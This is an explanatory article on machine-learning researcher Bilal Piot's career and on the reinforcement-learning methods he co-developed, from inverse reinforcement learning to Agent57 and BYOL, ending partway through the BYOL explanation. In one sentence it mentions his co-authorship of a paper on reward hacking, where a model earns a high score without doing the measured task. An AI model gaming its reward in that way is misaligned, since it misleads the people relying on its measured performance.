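# Bilal Piot: career and research, from learning by demonstration to learning from human preferences

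## Piot's career and the people he worked with

Bilal Piot is a French machine-learning researcher who works on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. He earned his doctorate in Metz in 2014, belonged to a research team in Lille, and moved to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, around 2016. His best-known work is collaborative and includes Agent57, a program that beat the human benchmark on a standard set of Atari video games, and BYOL, a method for learning from images without labels. Since 2023 he has also worked on training language models from human judgements, and this work includes a method called IPO (identity preference optimisation).

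*Piot, Bilal*, his author page on ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning papers, has 37 entries from 2012 to 2025. He is first author of four and sole author of none. The count is rough because one work appears twice, as a workshop paper and then as a conference paper, and some of his journal and speech-technology papers are missing. There is much less biographical material, so his career has to be pieced together from affiliations, a prize notice and the writings of one of his supervisors.

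### The doctorate in Metz

That supervisor is Matthieu Geist. In France, researchers who want to direct doctoral theses first write a habilitation, a second thesis that reviews their research so far. In his, *Contrôle optimal et apprentissage automatique, applications aux interactions homme-machine* (Geist, 2016), Geist listed the four doctoral students he had helped to supervise and gave Piot's dates as 2011–2014. Olivier Pietquin directed Piot's thesis and Geist co-directed it, estimating that he did about half of the supervision. Both men taught at Supélec, an engineering school with a campus in Metz. Piot's laboratory was UMI 2958, a joint unit of Georgia Tech and the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and his degree came from the Université de Lorraine.

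Geist's entry for Piot gives a French title about imitation learning and task transfer "for natural human–machine interactions". The finished thesis is titled *Apprentissage hors-ligne avec Démonstrations Expertes*, or "Offline learning with expert demonstrations", which still names the method but no longer mentions the application. "Offline" means that the learner has only a fixed set of recordings and cannot try things out. Geist attributed the interest in that restriction to the group's work on systems that talk to people. Recorded conversations are few and expensive, a simulated human is hard to build, and a real one quickly loses patience with a system that is still learning.

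Piot worked directly on one such application, laughter between people and computer characters. Supélec was a partner in Ilhaire, a European project on the subject, from 2012 to 2014. Piot appears in Geist's publication list as a co-author of a 2013 paper on a virtual agent that responds to laughter and as first author of a 2014 paper on predicting when to laugh.

Piot defended his thesis on 14 November 2014, according to *Dates clés et règlement*, the prize page of the French Association for Artificial Intelligence (AFIA). The following year, the association named him joint first runner-up for its thesis prize. CRIStAL, the Lille computer-science laboratory, reported this as a shared second place in *AFIA Thesis Award 2015* (2015). The winner, Jean-Guillaume Fages, had written on constraint programming. The other runner-up, Victor Gabillon, came from Lille and, like Piot, had written on reinforcement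 learning.

### Lille and the move to DeepMind

By the end of 2014 Piot also had an affiliation in Lille. *Difference of Convex Functions Programming for Reinforcement Learning*, which he wrote with Geist and Pietquin for that year's NIPS (now NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences), lists him in both Supélec's machine-learning group and SequeL, a team in Lille, with a Lille e-mail address. Pietquin, by then a professor at the University of Lille 1, was also affiliated with SequeL. The paper does not give Piot's job title. The affiliation would fit a postdoctoral researcher or a lecturer, and it does not show when the post began.

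SequeL, short for "sequential learning", was a joint team of the CNRS, the University of Lille and Inria, the French national institute for computer science. According to CRIStAL, the team's roughly two dozen members studied how an agent with a goal can learn to act well in an unfamiliar environment, and their work ranged from learning theory to recommendation systems and the Go program Crazy Stone.

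Rémi Munos and Michal Valko, two of Piot's most frequent later co-authors, were already at SequeL before his defence. Lazaric (2014) listed both among the SequeL researchers taking part in a project that was launched ten days before the defence, in the launch slides, *ANR ExTra-Learn*.

Piot next moved to DeepMind, probably in or around 2016. The Lille archive's record of *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a journal paper by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, lists two affiliations for both Piot and Pietquin, DeepMind in London and SequeL. The record has no publication date, but the name of the attached file includes the year 2016. Pietquin joined DeepMind as a research scientist that year, according to *Olivier Pietquin*, a staff profile from Earth Species Project. The two affiliations don't show whether Piot had already left Lille, since authors often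 finish a paper in one job and publish it from the next.

His current position is unconfirmed. ML Anthology lists three of his papers from 2025, all at the ICLR conference, but it does not give authors' employers.

This material includes no interviews or statements of opinion, and it gives no basis for attributing to Piot a position on AI risk or governance. He co-authored papers on "human alignment" and on "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. These are technical papers with thirteen and eighteen authors, so they are weak evidence of any one author's views on policy.

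### The main collaborators

Seven co-authors share nine or more entries with Piot in ML Anthology, and nobody else shares more than six. The table lists those seven, with the conference years of their first and last shared entries, and adds Julien Pérolat for the work on games. Several people not listed share at least as many entries with Piot as Pérolat does, including Yunhao Tang and Bernardo Avila Pires with six each.

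| Co-author | Shared entries | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Olivier Pietquin | 15 | 2012–2018 |
| Rémi Munos | 12 | 2018–2024 |
| Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar | 11 | 2018–2024 |
| Daniel Guo | 11 | 2020–2024 |
| Daniele Calandriello | 10 | 2022–2025 |
| Matthieu Geist | 9 | 2012–2024 |
| Michal Valko | 9 | 2020–2024 |
| Julien Pérolat | 5 | 2015–2018 |

Pietquin is named on every entry in the list up to 2017, on three of the five from 2018, and on none after that. He trained as an electrical engineer and took his doctorate in Mons, Belgium. After working at DeepMind, he became Google Brain's first hire in France. He is now chief scientist of Earth Species Project, an organisation that applies machine learning to animal communication.

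Geist was Pietquin's student before becoming his colleague. He defended his thesis, which applied reinforcement learning to steel production, in Metz in November 2009, and Munos was one of its two official reviewers. The Metz group therefore had a connection to Munos two years before Piot started there. Geist stayed at Supélec, which became part of CentraleSupélec in 2015, and kept publishing with Piot until 2017. Their next paper together, in 2024, was about Nash learning, which treats training from human preferences as a game.

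Munos was a research director at Inria and supervised several SequeL theses that won AFIA prizes. He and Piot were in the same team in 2014, but their first joint publications date from 2018, after Piot moved to London. Valko first published with Piot in 2020, on the BYOL paper. Valko and Alessandro Lazaric had supervised Calandriello's doctorate in SequeL, and his thesis shared AFIA's first prize in 2018, which La Voix du Nord reported in *Une des meilleures thèses françaises en intelligence artificielle est lilloise* (2018). Calandriello first published with Piot in 2022. Much of the group that wrote the later papers on human preferences had therefore been in the same Lille team, some of them years before they published with Piot.

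Pérolat is the first author of all five of his papers with Piot. They are about Markov games, in which several agents act in the same environment. CRIStAL lists a SequeL thesis from December 2017 called "Reinforcement Learning: The Multiplayer Case". The list omits authors' names, but the subject and date fit Pérolat.

Azar and Guo have no visible link to Metz or Lille. Azar first appears as a co-author in 2018, on three papers about exploration and the design of game-playing agents. Guo first appears in 2020, on four papers, including Agent57 and BYOL. Both co-wrote BLaDE, a 2022 workshop paper on exploration and the only listed publication since 2014 with Piot as first author. Pietquin is the only one of the eight whose current employer is clear from these sources.

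### What an author list can show

The first author of a machine-learning paper usually did the largest part of the work, the last is often the senior person who guided it, and the order in between carries much less information. Piot's early papers fit this loose convention well. Three of them list Piot first, then his co-director, Geist, and then his director, Pietquin. Two others list Edouard Klein first and Piot second or third. Klein was also a student of Geist and Pietquin, and his thesis was on inferring rewards from behaviour. It is reasonable to treat the first three papers as mainly Piot's work and the other two as mainly Klein's.

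Author order is harder to interpret on the DeepMind papers. Piot is second of seven authors on Agent57, eleventh of fourteen on BYOL and third of seven on IPO. He is last of eighteen on the Nash learning paper. Last place usually indicates a senior researcher overseeing a junior one, but that is doubtful here because the first author, Munos, was a research director when Piot was a student. Piot is also last on six other entries, all from 2022 or later, and several of those have first authors who came to the field after him. This pattern suggests a more senior role, though it doesn't show what he did on any given paper. Some papers have a footnote marking equal contributions or a paragraph on who did what, but ML Anthology includes neither, and without such a note it is almost impossible to tell from a middle position how the work was shared.

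### The basic concepts of reinforcement learning

Nearly all of this research starts from one mathematical model, the Markov decision process. Piot and colleagues define it in their 2014 paper by five components:

- a set of states S, the situations the agent can be in
- a set of actions A
- a reward function R, where R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s
- transition probabilities P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s
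- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The word "Markov" refers to the fact that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. In the 2014 paper, a policy π assigns one action to each state. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible responses.

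Suppose a telephone system that sells train tickets may have recognized a caller's destination incorrectly. If it books immediately, the booking has a 60% chance of being right. A correct booking has a reward of 10 and a wrong one has a reward of −10, so the average reward for booking now is 2. The call ends after either. The system can instead ask the caller to confirm, which has a reward of −1 because callers dislike being asked. With probability 0.8, the answer establishes the destination and the system can book correctly for a reward of 10. Otherwise, the chance of booking correctly remains 60%. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

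The reward for asking is −1, so a system that looked only at the next reward would never ask. The Q-function corrects for this. Q^π(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

Suppose the policy is always to book. Asking once and then returning to that policy has a value of −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) = 6.56, compared with 2 for booking now, so the policy can be improved.

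The best achievable values form the optimal Q-function, Q\*. It satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, b),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions b available there. If x is the optimal value of asking, the equation becomes x = −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2x), since a system that is still unsure should ask again. The solution is about 7.56. Once Q\* is known, the agent needs no further planning. It takes the action with the highest value in each state, and that policy is optimal.

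With two states, this takes one line of arithmetic. Piot and colleagues point out two obstacles in large problems. First, the table of values is too big to write down, so the Q-function has to be approximated with a manageable number of coefficients. Their paper uses a weighted sum of features of the state and action; later agents such as Agent57 use a neural network. Second, the transition probabilities are usually unknown, so the learner has only samples of what happened when someone took a given action in a given state.

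The equations also take the reward as given, but in practice someone has to choose it. If the penalty for asking the caller a question is 6 instead of 1, the value of asking falls to 1.56, below the value of 2 for booking at once, so the best policy is to guess. Neither penalty is obviously right, so a designer who has recordings of a good ticket clerk at work could try to learn from those instead.

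## Learning from expert demonstrations

A designer who has recordings of the ticket clerk can use them in two ways. Imitation learning copies the clerk's policy directly. In its simplest form this is classification, where a program learns to predict the clerk's action (the label) from the recorded situation (the input). Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward that the clerk seems to be maximising, then trains an agent to maximise it. Piot's doctoral research compared the two approaches, showed how they correspond, and combined them.

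Classification is easier, but as Geist points out, a plain classifier uses only the state and action in a recording and ignores the state that came next. It also treats all wrong actions as equally bad, even if one delays the caller by a few seconds and another books the wrong train. A reward can score these mistakes differently, and an agent can optimise the same reward again if conditions change.

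### The difficulty of inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning has too many solutions. If every action earns zero, every policy is optimal, including the clerk's. Requiring the clerk's policy to be the only optimal one excludes the zero reward but leaves infinitely many others, since doubling every reward, for example, changes no decision.

Most methods of the time narrowed the choice by matching trajectories. They started with a guess at the reward, computed the best policy for it, compared that policy's behaviour with the expert's, adjusted the guess and repeated. Each round therefore required solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, which was slow and added errors. Many of these methods also needed a simulator or known transition probabilities, and the Metz group had neither for conversations with people. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, still describes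 the problem as ill-posed and most of the algorithms as iterative.

Edouard Klein led work on two methods that avoid the repeated planning. Both use a similarity between classifiers and Q-functions. Many classifiers score each possible label and choose the one with the highest score, just as an agent with a Q-function chooses the action with the highest value.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) used this similarity to replace the repeated planning with a single classification problem. Its method, SCIRL, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. For each state and action, it estimates the discounted total of each feature that the expert will go on to collect. The expert's Q-function is a weighted sum of these totals, with the same weights as the reward. SCIRL therefore trains a classifier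 to score the expert's action highest using a weighted sum of the totals, and the learned weights define a reward. Estimating the totals is much easier than finding an optimal policy because it involves only the expert's fixed policy.

Klein and colleagues proved that the expert's policy is close to optimal for the resulting reward if the estimated totals and the classifier are accurate. A reward of zero everywhere would also satisfy this guarantee. Geist argues that training should not produce zero weights, because the classifier would then choose at random. The group tested SCIRL on a car-driving simulator, where a heuristic let the algorithm learn from the expert's trajectories alone.

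The second method, the cascaded approach of 2013 (CSI), starts with an ordinary classifier and its score q. It treats q as if it were an optimal Q-function and works backwards through the Bellman equation to the reward that would produce it:

R(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max q(s′, b)

Suppose an action has a score of 2.0, γ is 0.9, and the best score in the next state is 1.5. The reward is then 2.0 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.65. CSI calculates this reward for each recorded transition and fits a regression to the rewards, which extends them to states and actions not in the recordings. Ideally, the recordings include some actions the expert would not have taken, because otherwise they contain little information about where those actions lead.

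In the ticket example, asking the caller has an optimal value of about 7.56, and the best value afterwards averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7.56, or about 9.51. The formula gives 7.56 − 0.9 × 9.51 = −1, which matches the penalty the designer set. But a classifier won't necessarily learn the true Q-function, because it only has to give the clerk's action the highest score. Doubling all its scores would leave that action on top but double the rewards. CSI therefore finds a reward that fits the expert's behaviour, which may not be the expert's actual reward.

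Klein (2013) presented both methods as main contributions of his thesis, *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*. He considered CSI simpler to use because it needs only standard classification and regression tools.

### Is the reward worth estimating?

Even with these methods, an agent must still optimise the reward before it can imitate an expert. In 2013, Piot, Geist and Pietquin therefore asked in *Learning from Demonstrations* whether this extra step was worthwhile or whether learning the policy directly was enough.

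In theory, plain classification has a stronger guarantee than SCIRL or CSI. If a classifier rarely disagrees with the expert, its policy earns nearly as much as the expert's under any reward, including the unknown one the expert is pursuing. The guarantees for SCIRL and CSI cover only the reward they estimate, and include an extra term for estimation error. However, these bounds are very loose, because they grow with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99. Even in the most favourable case, the bound allows a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time to fall short of the expert by the largest possible amount.

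The three researchers also ran experiments on Garnets, which are randomly generated Markov decision processes with a chosen number of states, actions and possible next states per action. Garnets are small enough for a computer to find the optimal policy exactly, and that policy served as the expert. The reward, which was hidden from all the learning methods, was dense in some problems, with a value for every state and action. In others it was sparse and depended only on the state.

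According to Geist, classification was competitive when the reward was dense and gave the best results on average. When the reward was sparse, inverse reinforcement learning did better, and SCIRL and CSI did best of all. His informal explanation is that with a sparse reward the agent has to plan further ahead, so the dynamics matter more. When the team changed the dynamics after the demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning did better than even a classifier that copied the expert's original policy perfectly. A copied policy stays the same when the environment changes, while an agent with a reward can work out a new one.

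The abstract of a companion version, *Learning from demonstrations*, calls the answers "partial", which seems right. Garnets let researchers vary one property at a time, but their random transitions are very different from those in a conversation. The answers are also hard to apply in practice because someone with only recordings does not know whether the expert's reward is dense or sparse.

### The correspondence between the two approaches

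In their journal paper on bridging the two fields, Piot and colleagues proved that the similarity Klein's methods used is exact. Their proof uses what they call set-policies, which give each state a set of acceptable actions instead of a single one, since an expert may have several equally good options. If the clerk sometimes confirms the date first and sometimes the destination, both actions belong to the set.

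The inverse problem is then to find a reward under which the expert's actions, and no others, are optimal. Requiring only that the expert's actions be optimal would allow the zero reward, which makes every action optimal. The stricter condition rules it out unless the expert uses every action.

The backwards Bellman formula connects the two problems by turning any score function into exactly one reward. Conversely, any reward has exactly one optimal Q-function, which can serve as a score function. Each score function that ranks exactly the expert's actions highest therefore corresponds to one reward under which exactly those actions are optimal, so finding one is equivalent to finding the other.

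CSI and SCIRL both use this correspondence. CSI finds a score and converts it to a reward, while SCIRL searches among rewards for one whose Q-function is a good score. The correspondence shows that a classifier's scores already contain the information in a reward once the transition probabilities are known. It does not reduce the number of solutions, because there are also infinitely many suitable scores. In experiments by Piot and colleagues, algorithms based on set-policies outperformed standard methods of both kinds and were more robust.

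### Combining demonstrations with other data

If every score function implies a reward, a classifier can take the dynamics into account without a separate step to estimate the reward. Piot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, built a method called RCAL on this idea. Classifiers often include a penalty for complicated solutions, to stop them from fitting accidents in the data. RCAL penalises the implied reward instead:

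loss = classification error + λ × average of |R_q(s, a)|

Here R_q is the reward that the backwards formula gives for the score q, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, the score of 2.0 implied a reward of 0.65. The penalty pushes that score towards 1.35, where the implied reward is zero, unless the demonstrations support a higher score. The method therefore favours explanations in which the expert pursues only a few rewards.

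RCAL has no planning step. It can also use boosting, which builds a complicated function by adding up many simple ones, so nobody has to choose the features in advance. Geist reports that it generally did better than both classification and inverse reinforcement learning, regardless of which one the test conditions favoured. But it has no theoretical guarantee, and it still outputs a policy, so it performs poorly when the dynamics change.

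This work was partly motivated by the Ilhaire project, in which the Metz group worked on a computer character that had to decide when to laugh and how strongly. The character either watched a funny video with a person or asked questions in a game where the player must not answer "yes" or "no", while a second person looked on. It received indicators of people's laughter and its intensity, along with information about the video or the game. Writing down a reward for laughing at the right moment is difficult, but recording a person in the character's place is fairly easy. The group also had no realistic simulator, so it needed methods that could learn from recordings alone. Geist describes the set-up but gives no figures for how well the character performed.

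In other applications, a reward and some expert demonstrations are both available. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted Bellman Residual Minimization Handling Expert Demonstrations*, combined the two sources in one loss. The first part is the Bellman residual, the amount by which a candidate Q-function fails to satisfy the Bellman equation. For a deterministic transition with reward r, this is

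|r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)|

The second part is an expert margin term, which is positive unless the expert's action scores higher than every other action by a set amount. The method is ordinary reinforcement learning from recorded data if the demonstrations have zero weight, and becomes classification if their weight is very large. RCAL is closely related, since its penalty is the same residual with every recorded reward set to zero. The main competing method, APID, alternates between evaluating its current policy and improving it. Geist objects that the values of an imperfect policy may conflict with the expert's choices, and he reports that the residual method did better on the problems tested.

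The residual is hard to minimise because it is not convex, so a search that goes steadily downhill may stop in a dip that is not the lowest point. At NIPS in 2014, Piot and colleagues showed that it can be written as one convex function minus another, which lets an algorithm solve a series of easier convex problems instead. Solving each one never increases the residual, but the algorithm may still miss the lowest point. The team also derived an error bound with a factor of 2/(1 − γ), compared with 2γ/(1 − γ)² for standard methods. At γ = 0.99 these factors are 200 and 19,800, but the two are not directly comparable because they multiply different kinds of error. On 50 Garnets, the new method performed about as well as two standard algorithms and varied less between data sets. The reviewers liked the theory, but one called the empirical evaluation "very weak" and wrote that the contribution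 would be questionable if the method never beat the standard one. Piot and colleagues conceded that the experiments were limited. In a 2016 follow-up, *Difference of Convex Functions Programming Applied to Control with Expert Data*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin again used Garnets. The technique improved RCAL in 86.6% of 2,000 runs but had no clear advantage when rewards were also available.

### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

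Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) tested the margin term on a larger scale at DeepMind. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, they added it to a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates a Q-function from images of the screen. Piot is sixth of the fourteen authors, and the paper credits the margin term to his 2014 work with Geist and Pietquin. The method, DQfD, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018.

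DQfD first trains on human demonstrations alone, for 750,000 updates, and only then starts to play. Its loss has four parts:

- a one-step error, which compares the value of an action with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state
- a ten-step error, which does the same over ten steps so that information about later rewards reaches earlier states faster
- the expert margin term
- a small penalty on large network weights, to reduce overfitting

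The margin term solves a problem with the first two. A person playing a game tries only a few of the possible actions in each situation, so the recordings contain nothing about the rest. The network may give an untried action an absurdly high value, and the Bellman equation then spreads that value to earlier states. For a state in which the demonstrator chose action a_E, the margin term is

max [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

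where l is 0 for the demonstrator's action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the demonstrator jumped, and the network values jumping at 3.0, going left at 2.5 and going right at 1.0. After adding the margin, the three numbers are 3.0, 3.3 and 1.8, so the loss is 3.3 − 3.0 = 0.3. Jumping already has the highest value, but its lead over going left is too small. If the value of going left falls to 2.2, the loss is zero. Going right contributes nothing, since it is already far enough behind.

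Once the agent starts playing, it trains on a mixture of its own experience and the demonstrations, which it never deletes. The margin term applies only to the demonstrations, so the agent can find better actions in situations the human did not record.

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games. A human played each game between three and twelve times, which gave between 5,574 and 75,472 transitions per game. The team compared DQfD with a strong deep Q-network that had no demonstrations and with a network that only imitated the human. Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than the network without demonstrations on 41 games, and that network needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD beat the human's best demonstration on 14 games, while the network that only imitated the human did worse than the human on all 42.

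DQfD also had the highest published score on 11 games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where rewards are so rare that an agent exploring at random hardly ever finds one. No earlier method had earned any positive reward on Pitfall. These records are weaker evidence than the comparison of early learning, because the researchers compared DQfD's score over its best stretch of three million steps with other groups' published scores, which were measured differently.

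The evidence for the margin term itself comes from two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Removing it made the agent start with much lower scores and improve more slowly, and removing the ten-step error hurt early performance almost as much. Replacing the margin with a more common classification loss also gave worse results, but that version still did far better than two methods that only added the demonstrations to the agent's memory. Some form of imitation loss clearly mattered on these games, but the evidence for the margin term in particular is weaker.

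### When an imitator mistakes its own actions for evidence

Hester and colleagues noted that human demonstrations are hard to learn from partly because the person may be using information that the agent cannot see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can cause an error that more data will not remove. Piot is listed ninth of nineteen authors on this DeepMind report.

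Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without being told where the prize was, learns that each box is chosen half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize. Both are true of the recordings. But if the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, when the real probability is one half. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew. The model wrongly treats its own random choice as the same kind of evidence.

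The error can also affect what an agent does next. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot-machine arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator should start by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best. If it pulls arm 3 and treats the pull as if the expert had made it, its estimate for that arm rises to 60%. If the arm then pays nothing, the estimate falls only to 33%, which is still higher than at the start. The correct figure is about 8%. In two of the three runs shown in the report, this kind of imitator ended up mostly pulling a wrong arm. In all three runs where the imitator learned only from the payouts, it came to favour the best arm.

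The same problem can arise in language models, which learn from text by people who knew things that the text does not state. When a model continues a conversation, its earlier sentences become part of the input for the next prediction. If it has guessed that cheeseburgers are on the menu, it may treat that guess as information about the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear, and larger when it is ambiguous. They illustrate the effect with an invented dialogue and do not measure how often real models make this mistake.

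Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert indicates the right action. The model then learns to predict the expert's choice without treating its own as evidence. This requires an expert who is available throughout training. They described the general problem as open when there is only a fixed set of recordings, as in Piot's thesis. The Metz methods avoid the problem by assuming that the learner sees everything the expert's decision depends on.

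## Exploration and self-supervised learning at DeepMind

DQfD relied on a human player to show the agent where the rewards were in games such as Montezuma's Revenge. At DeepMind, Piot also worked on agents that must find such rewards on their own. This is hard because an agent learns only from what it tries. If the ticket system always books, for example, it never learns that asking the caller to confirm would earn more reward.

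The usual remedy was epsilon-greedy exploration. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability it picks one at random. This works well when rewards are frequent. But if a reward is 20 correct actions away and each step offers four choices, an agent acting at random takes the right path only about once in a trillion (4²⁰) attempts. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of actions to reach the first reward.

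### Noisy Networks and Rainbow

Fortunato, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, put the randomness inside the neural network. A footnote marks Meire Fortunato, Azar and Piot as equal contributors. An ordinary network stores one number for each weight. A noisy network stores two, a mean μ and a noise level σ, and computes the weight from them:

w = μ + σ·ε

Here ε is a random number with an average of zero. If μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, an ε of 1 gives a weight of 0.7 and an ε of −2 gives 0.1. The agent always takes the action that the noisy network scores highest. Training adjusts σ as well as μ, so nobody has to decide in advance how much the agent should explore.

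Changing a weight can alter the agent's choices in many states at once, which might produce a sustained new behaviour instead of a single unusual action. This advantage is limited in the noisy version of DQN, the standard deep Q-network, because the agent redraws the noise before every action. The noisy version of A3C, an agent that learns its policy directly, keeps the same noise for several steps.

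Fortunato and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player's score. The median score rose from 83 to 123 for DQN, from 132 to 172 for an improved version of DQN, and from 80 to 94 for A3C. The team acknowledged that, besides better exploration, some of the gain might come from the noise changing the function that training minimises. The noise in the second-to-last layer increased in three of the five games they examined, so the networks did not simply learn to switch it off.

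Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined noisy networks with five other improvements to DQN. Piot is eighth of the ten authors. The team then removed one component at a time:

| Component | Change to DQN | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay | Trains more often on past transitions with large errors | Large drop in the median score |
| Multi-step learning | Counts the rewards of three steps before using an estimate | Large drop in the median score |
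| Distributional learning | Predicts the probabilities of different returns, not only the average | No difference for 40 million frames, then lower scores |
| Noisy networks | Explores through random weights | Lower median, with large losses in some games and small gains in others |
| Dueling network | Estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action | Little change in the median |
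| Double Q-learning | Chooses the next action with one network and values it with another | Little change in the median |

Rainbow's median score was 223% of the human level, compared with 79% for DQN and 164% for the best agent with a single improvement. It matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames of a 200-million-frame run. Removing one part at a time shows what that part adds to the other five, which may differ from its value alone. Double Q-learning, for instance, corrects overestimated values, but Rainbow already limited its estimates to between −10 and 10, and Hessel and colleagues suspected that this limit also counteracted overestimation.

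### Never Give Up

Rainbow had no intrinsic reward, which is a reward the agent gives itself for reaching something new or hard to predict. An agent that uses intrinsic reward maximises the game's reward plus β times the intrinsic reward, where β sets how much novelty counts. In many earlier methods, the intrinsic reward for a place faded permanently once the place was familiar. The agent then had no incentive to return, even if an unexplored path started there.

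*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by multiplying two kinds of novelty. Piot is fifth of the eleven authors. To measure novelty within an episode, the agent stores a compact description of everything it has seen so far in that episode. It compares each new observation with the most similar ones in this memory to estimate n, the number of times it has been somewhere similar. The episode bonus is about 1/√n. The memory is empty at the start of each episode, so the agent is rewarded again for visiting familiar rooms.

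The second factor, α, measures novelty over the agent's lifetime. One network has fixed random weights, and another learns to predict its outputs. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as the agent sees more of them. The full bonus is

intrinsic reward = (1/√n) × α, with α limited to between 1 and 5.

If n is 4 and α is 3, the reward is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Once the place is thoroughly familiar, α falls to its minimum of 1, and the agent still earns 0.5.

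The descriptions in memory have to leave out changes that don't matter, so the team trained the network that produces them to work out which action the agent took between two successive observations. Passing cars or flickering lights don't help with that task, so the training does little to make the network record them. In a test maze whose walls changed colour at every step, an agent using the trained network searched each branch before turning back. With an untrained network, the agent moved back and forth between two squares, because the new colours made every moment look novel.

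The complete agent learned 32 policies in one network, with β ranging from 0 to 0.3, and used the β = 0 policy to play for points. After 35 billion frames per game, it beat the human level on 51 of the 57 games. It averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall, where no earlier agent had scored without demonstrations or hand-made features. In a version with a single policy, removing the lifetime factor cut the score on Montezuma's Revenge from 8,700 to 3,000 but raised it on Pitfall from 9,400 to 15,200. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggested that Pitfall's on-screen timer might be a false source of novelty.

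### Agent57

Never Give Up did no better than random play on Surround, a game in which the player traps an opponent. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) attributed such failures to using one network for two very different rewards. A footnote in the paper marks Piot and three others as equal contributors.

They illustrated the conflict with an empty room containing a coin that ends the episode. To maximise the game's reward, the agent should walk straight to the coin. To maximise novelty, it should avoid the coin and visit every other square. Agent57 therefore has two networks, each trained on its own reward, and adds their estimates:

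Q = Q_game + β × Q_intrinsic

With this change, the score on Surround rose to nearly the maximum.

Agent57 also decides how much to explore. Never Give Up had divided its playing time equally among its 32 policies, each with its own β and discount factor γ. Agent57 instead picks a policy before each episode using a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose rewards are unknown. The episode's game score is the bandit's reward. While the agent collects experience, the bandit uses only the last 160 episodes, because the best choice changes as the agent improves.

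The choice of γ matters most in Skiing, where the penalty for missing a gate comes only at the end of the run. A reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value when γ is 0.99 and about 90% when γ is 0.9999. Using the higher value in every game made training unstable, but the bandit could select it for Skiing alone. The final change, doubling the length of the sequences used to train the network's memory, helped most in the game Solaris.

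Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans ahead, had beaten it on 51. MuZero's median score was higher, at 2,382% of the human level against 1,933%, but it learned nothing on the game Venture. Agent57's advantage was therefore in its worst games. The benchmark's human scores may also understate how well people can play.

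Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames of training, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, which is 390 times the length of a Rainbow run and about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) described a successor, MEME, that needed much less training. On Asterix, MEME scored about 862,000 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had scored about 763,000 after 90 billion. On Alien, though, MEME had only a third of Agent57's score after a billion frames.

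### BYOL

Never Give Up's bonus depended on a good compact description of the screen, which researchers call a representation. Systems that process photographs also need good representations. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, a method for learning them from unlabelled images. Piot is a co-author, but not one of the first five, who contributed equally.

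The leading methods at the time were contrastive. They trained a network to give similar representations to two altered views of one image, and different representations to views of different images, known as negative examples. They often needed very large batches of images to provide enough useful negatives. BYOL has none. It uses two networks, called online and target, and repeats four steps:

1. Make two views of an image by cropping, flipping, blurring and changing its colours.
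2. Pass one view through the online network and the other through the target network.
3. Use a small extra network, the predictor, to guess the target's output from the online network's output. The loss is 2 − 2 × the cosine of the angle between the guess and the target, so it is zero when they point in the same direction.
4. Adjust the online network and predictor to reduce the loss, then move each target weight slightly towards the matching online weight.

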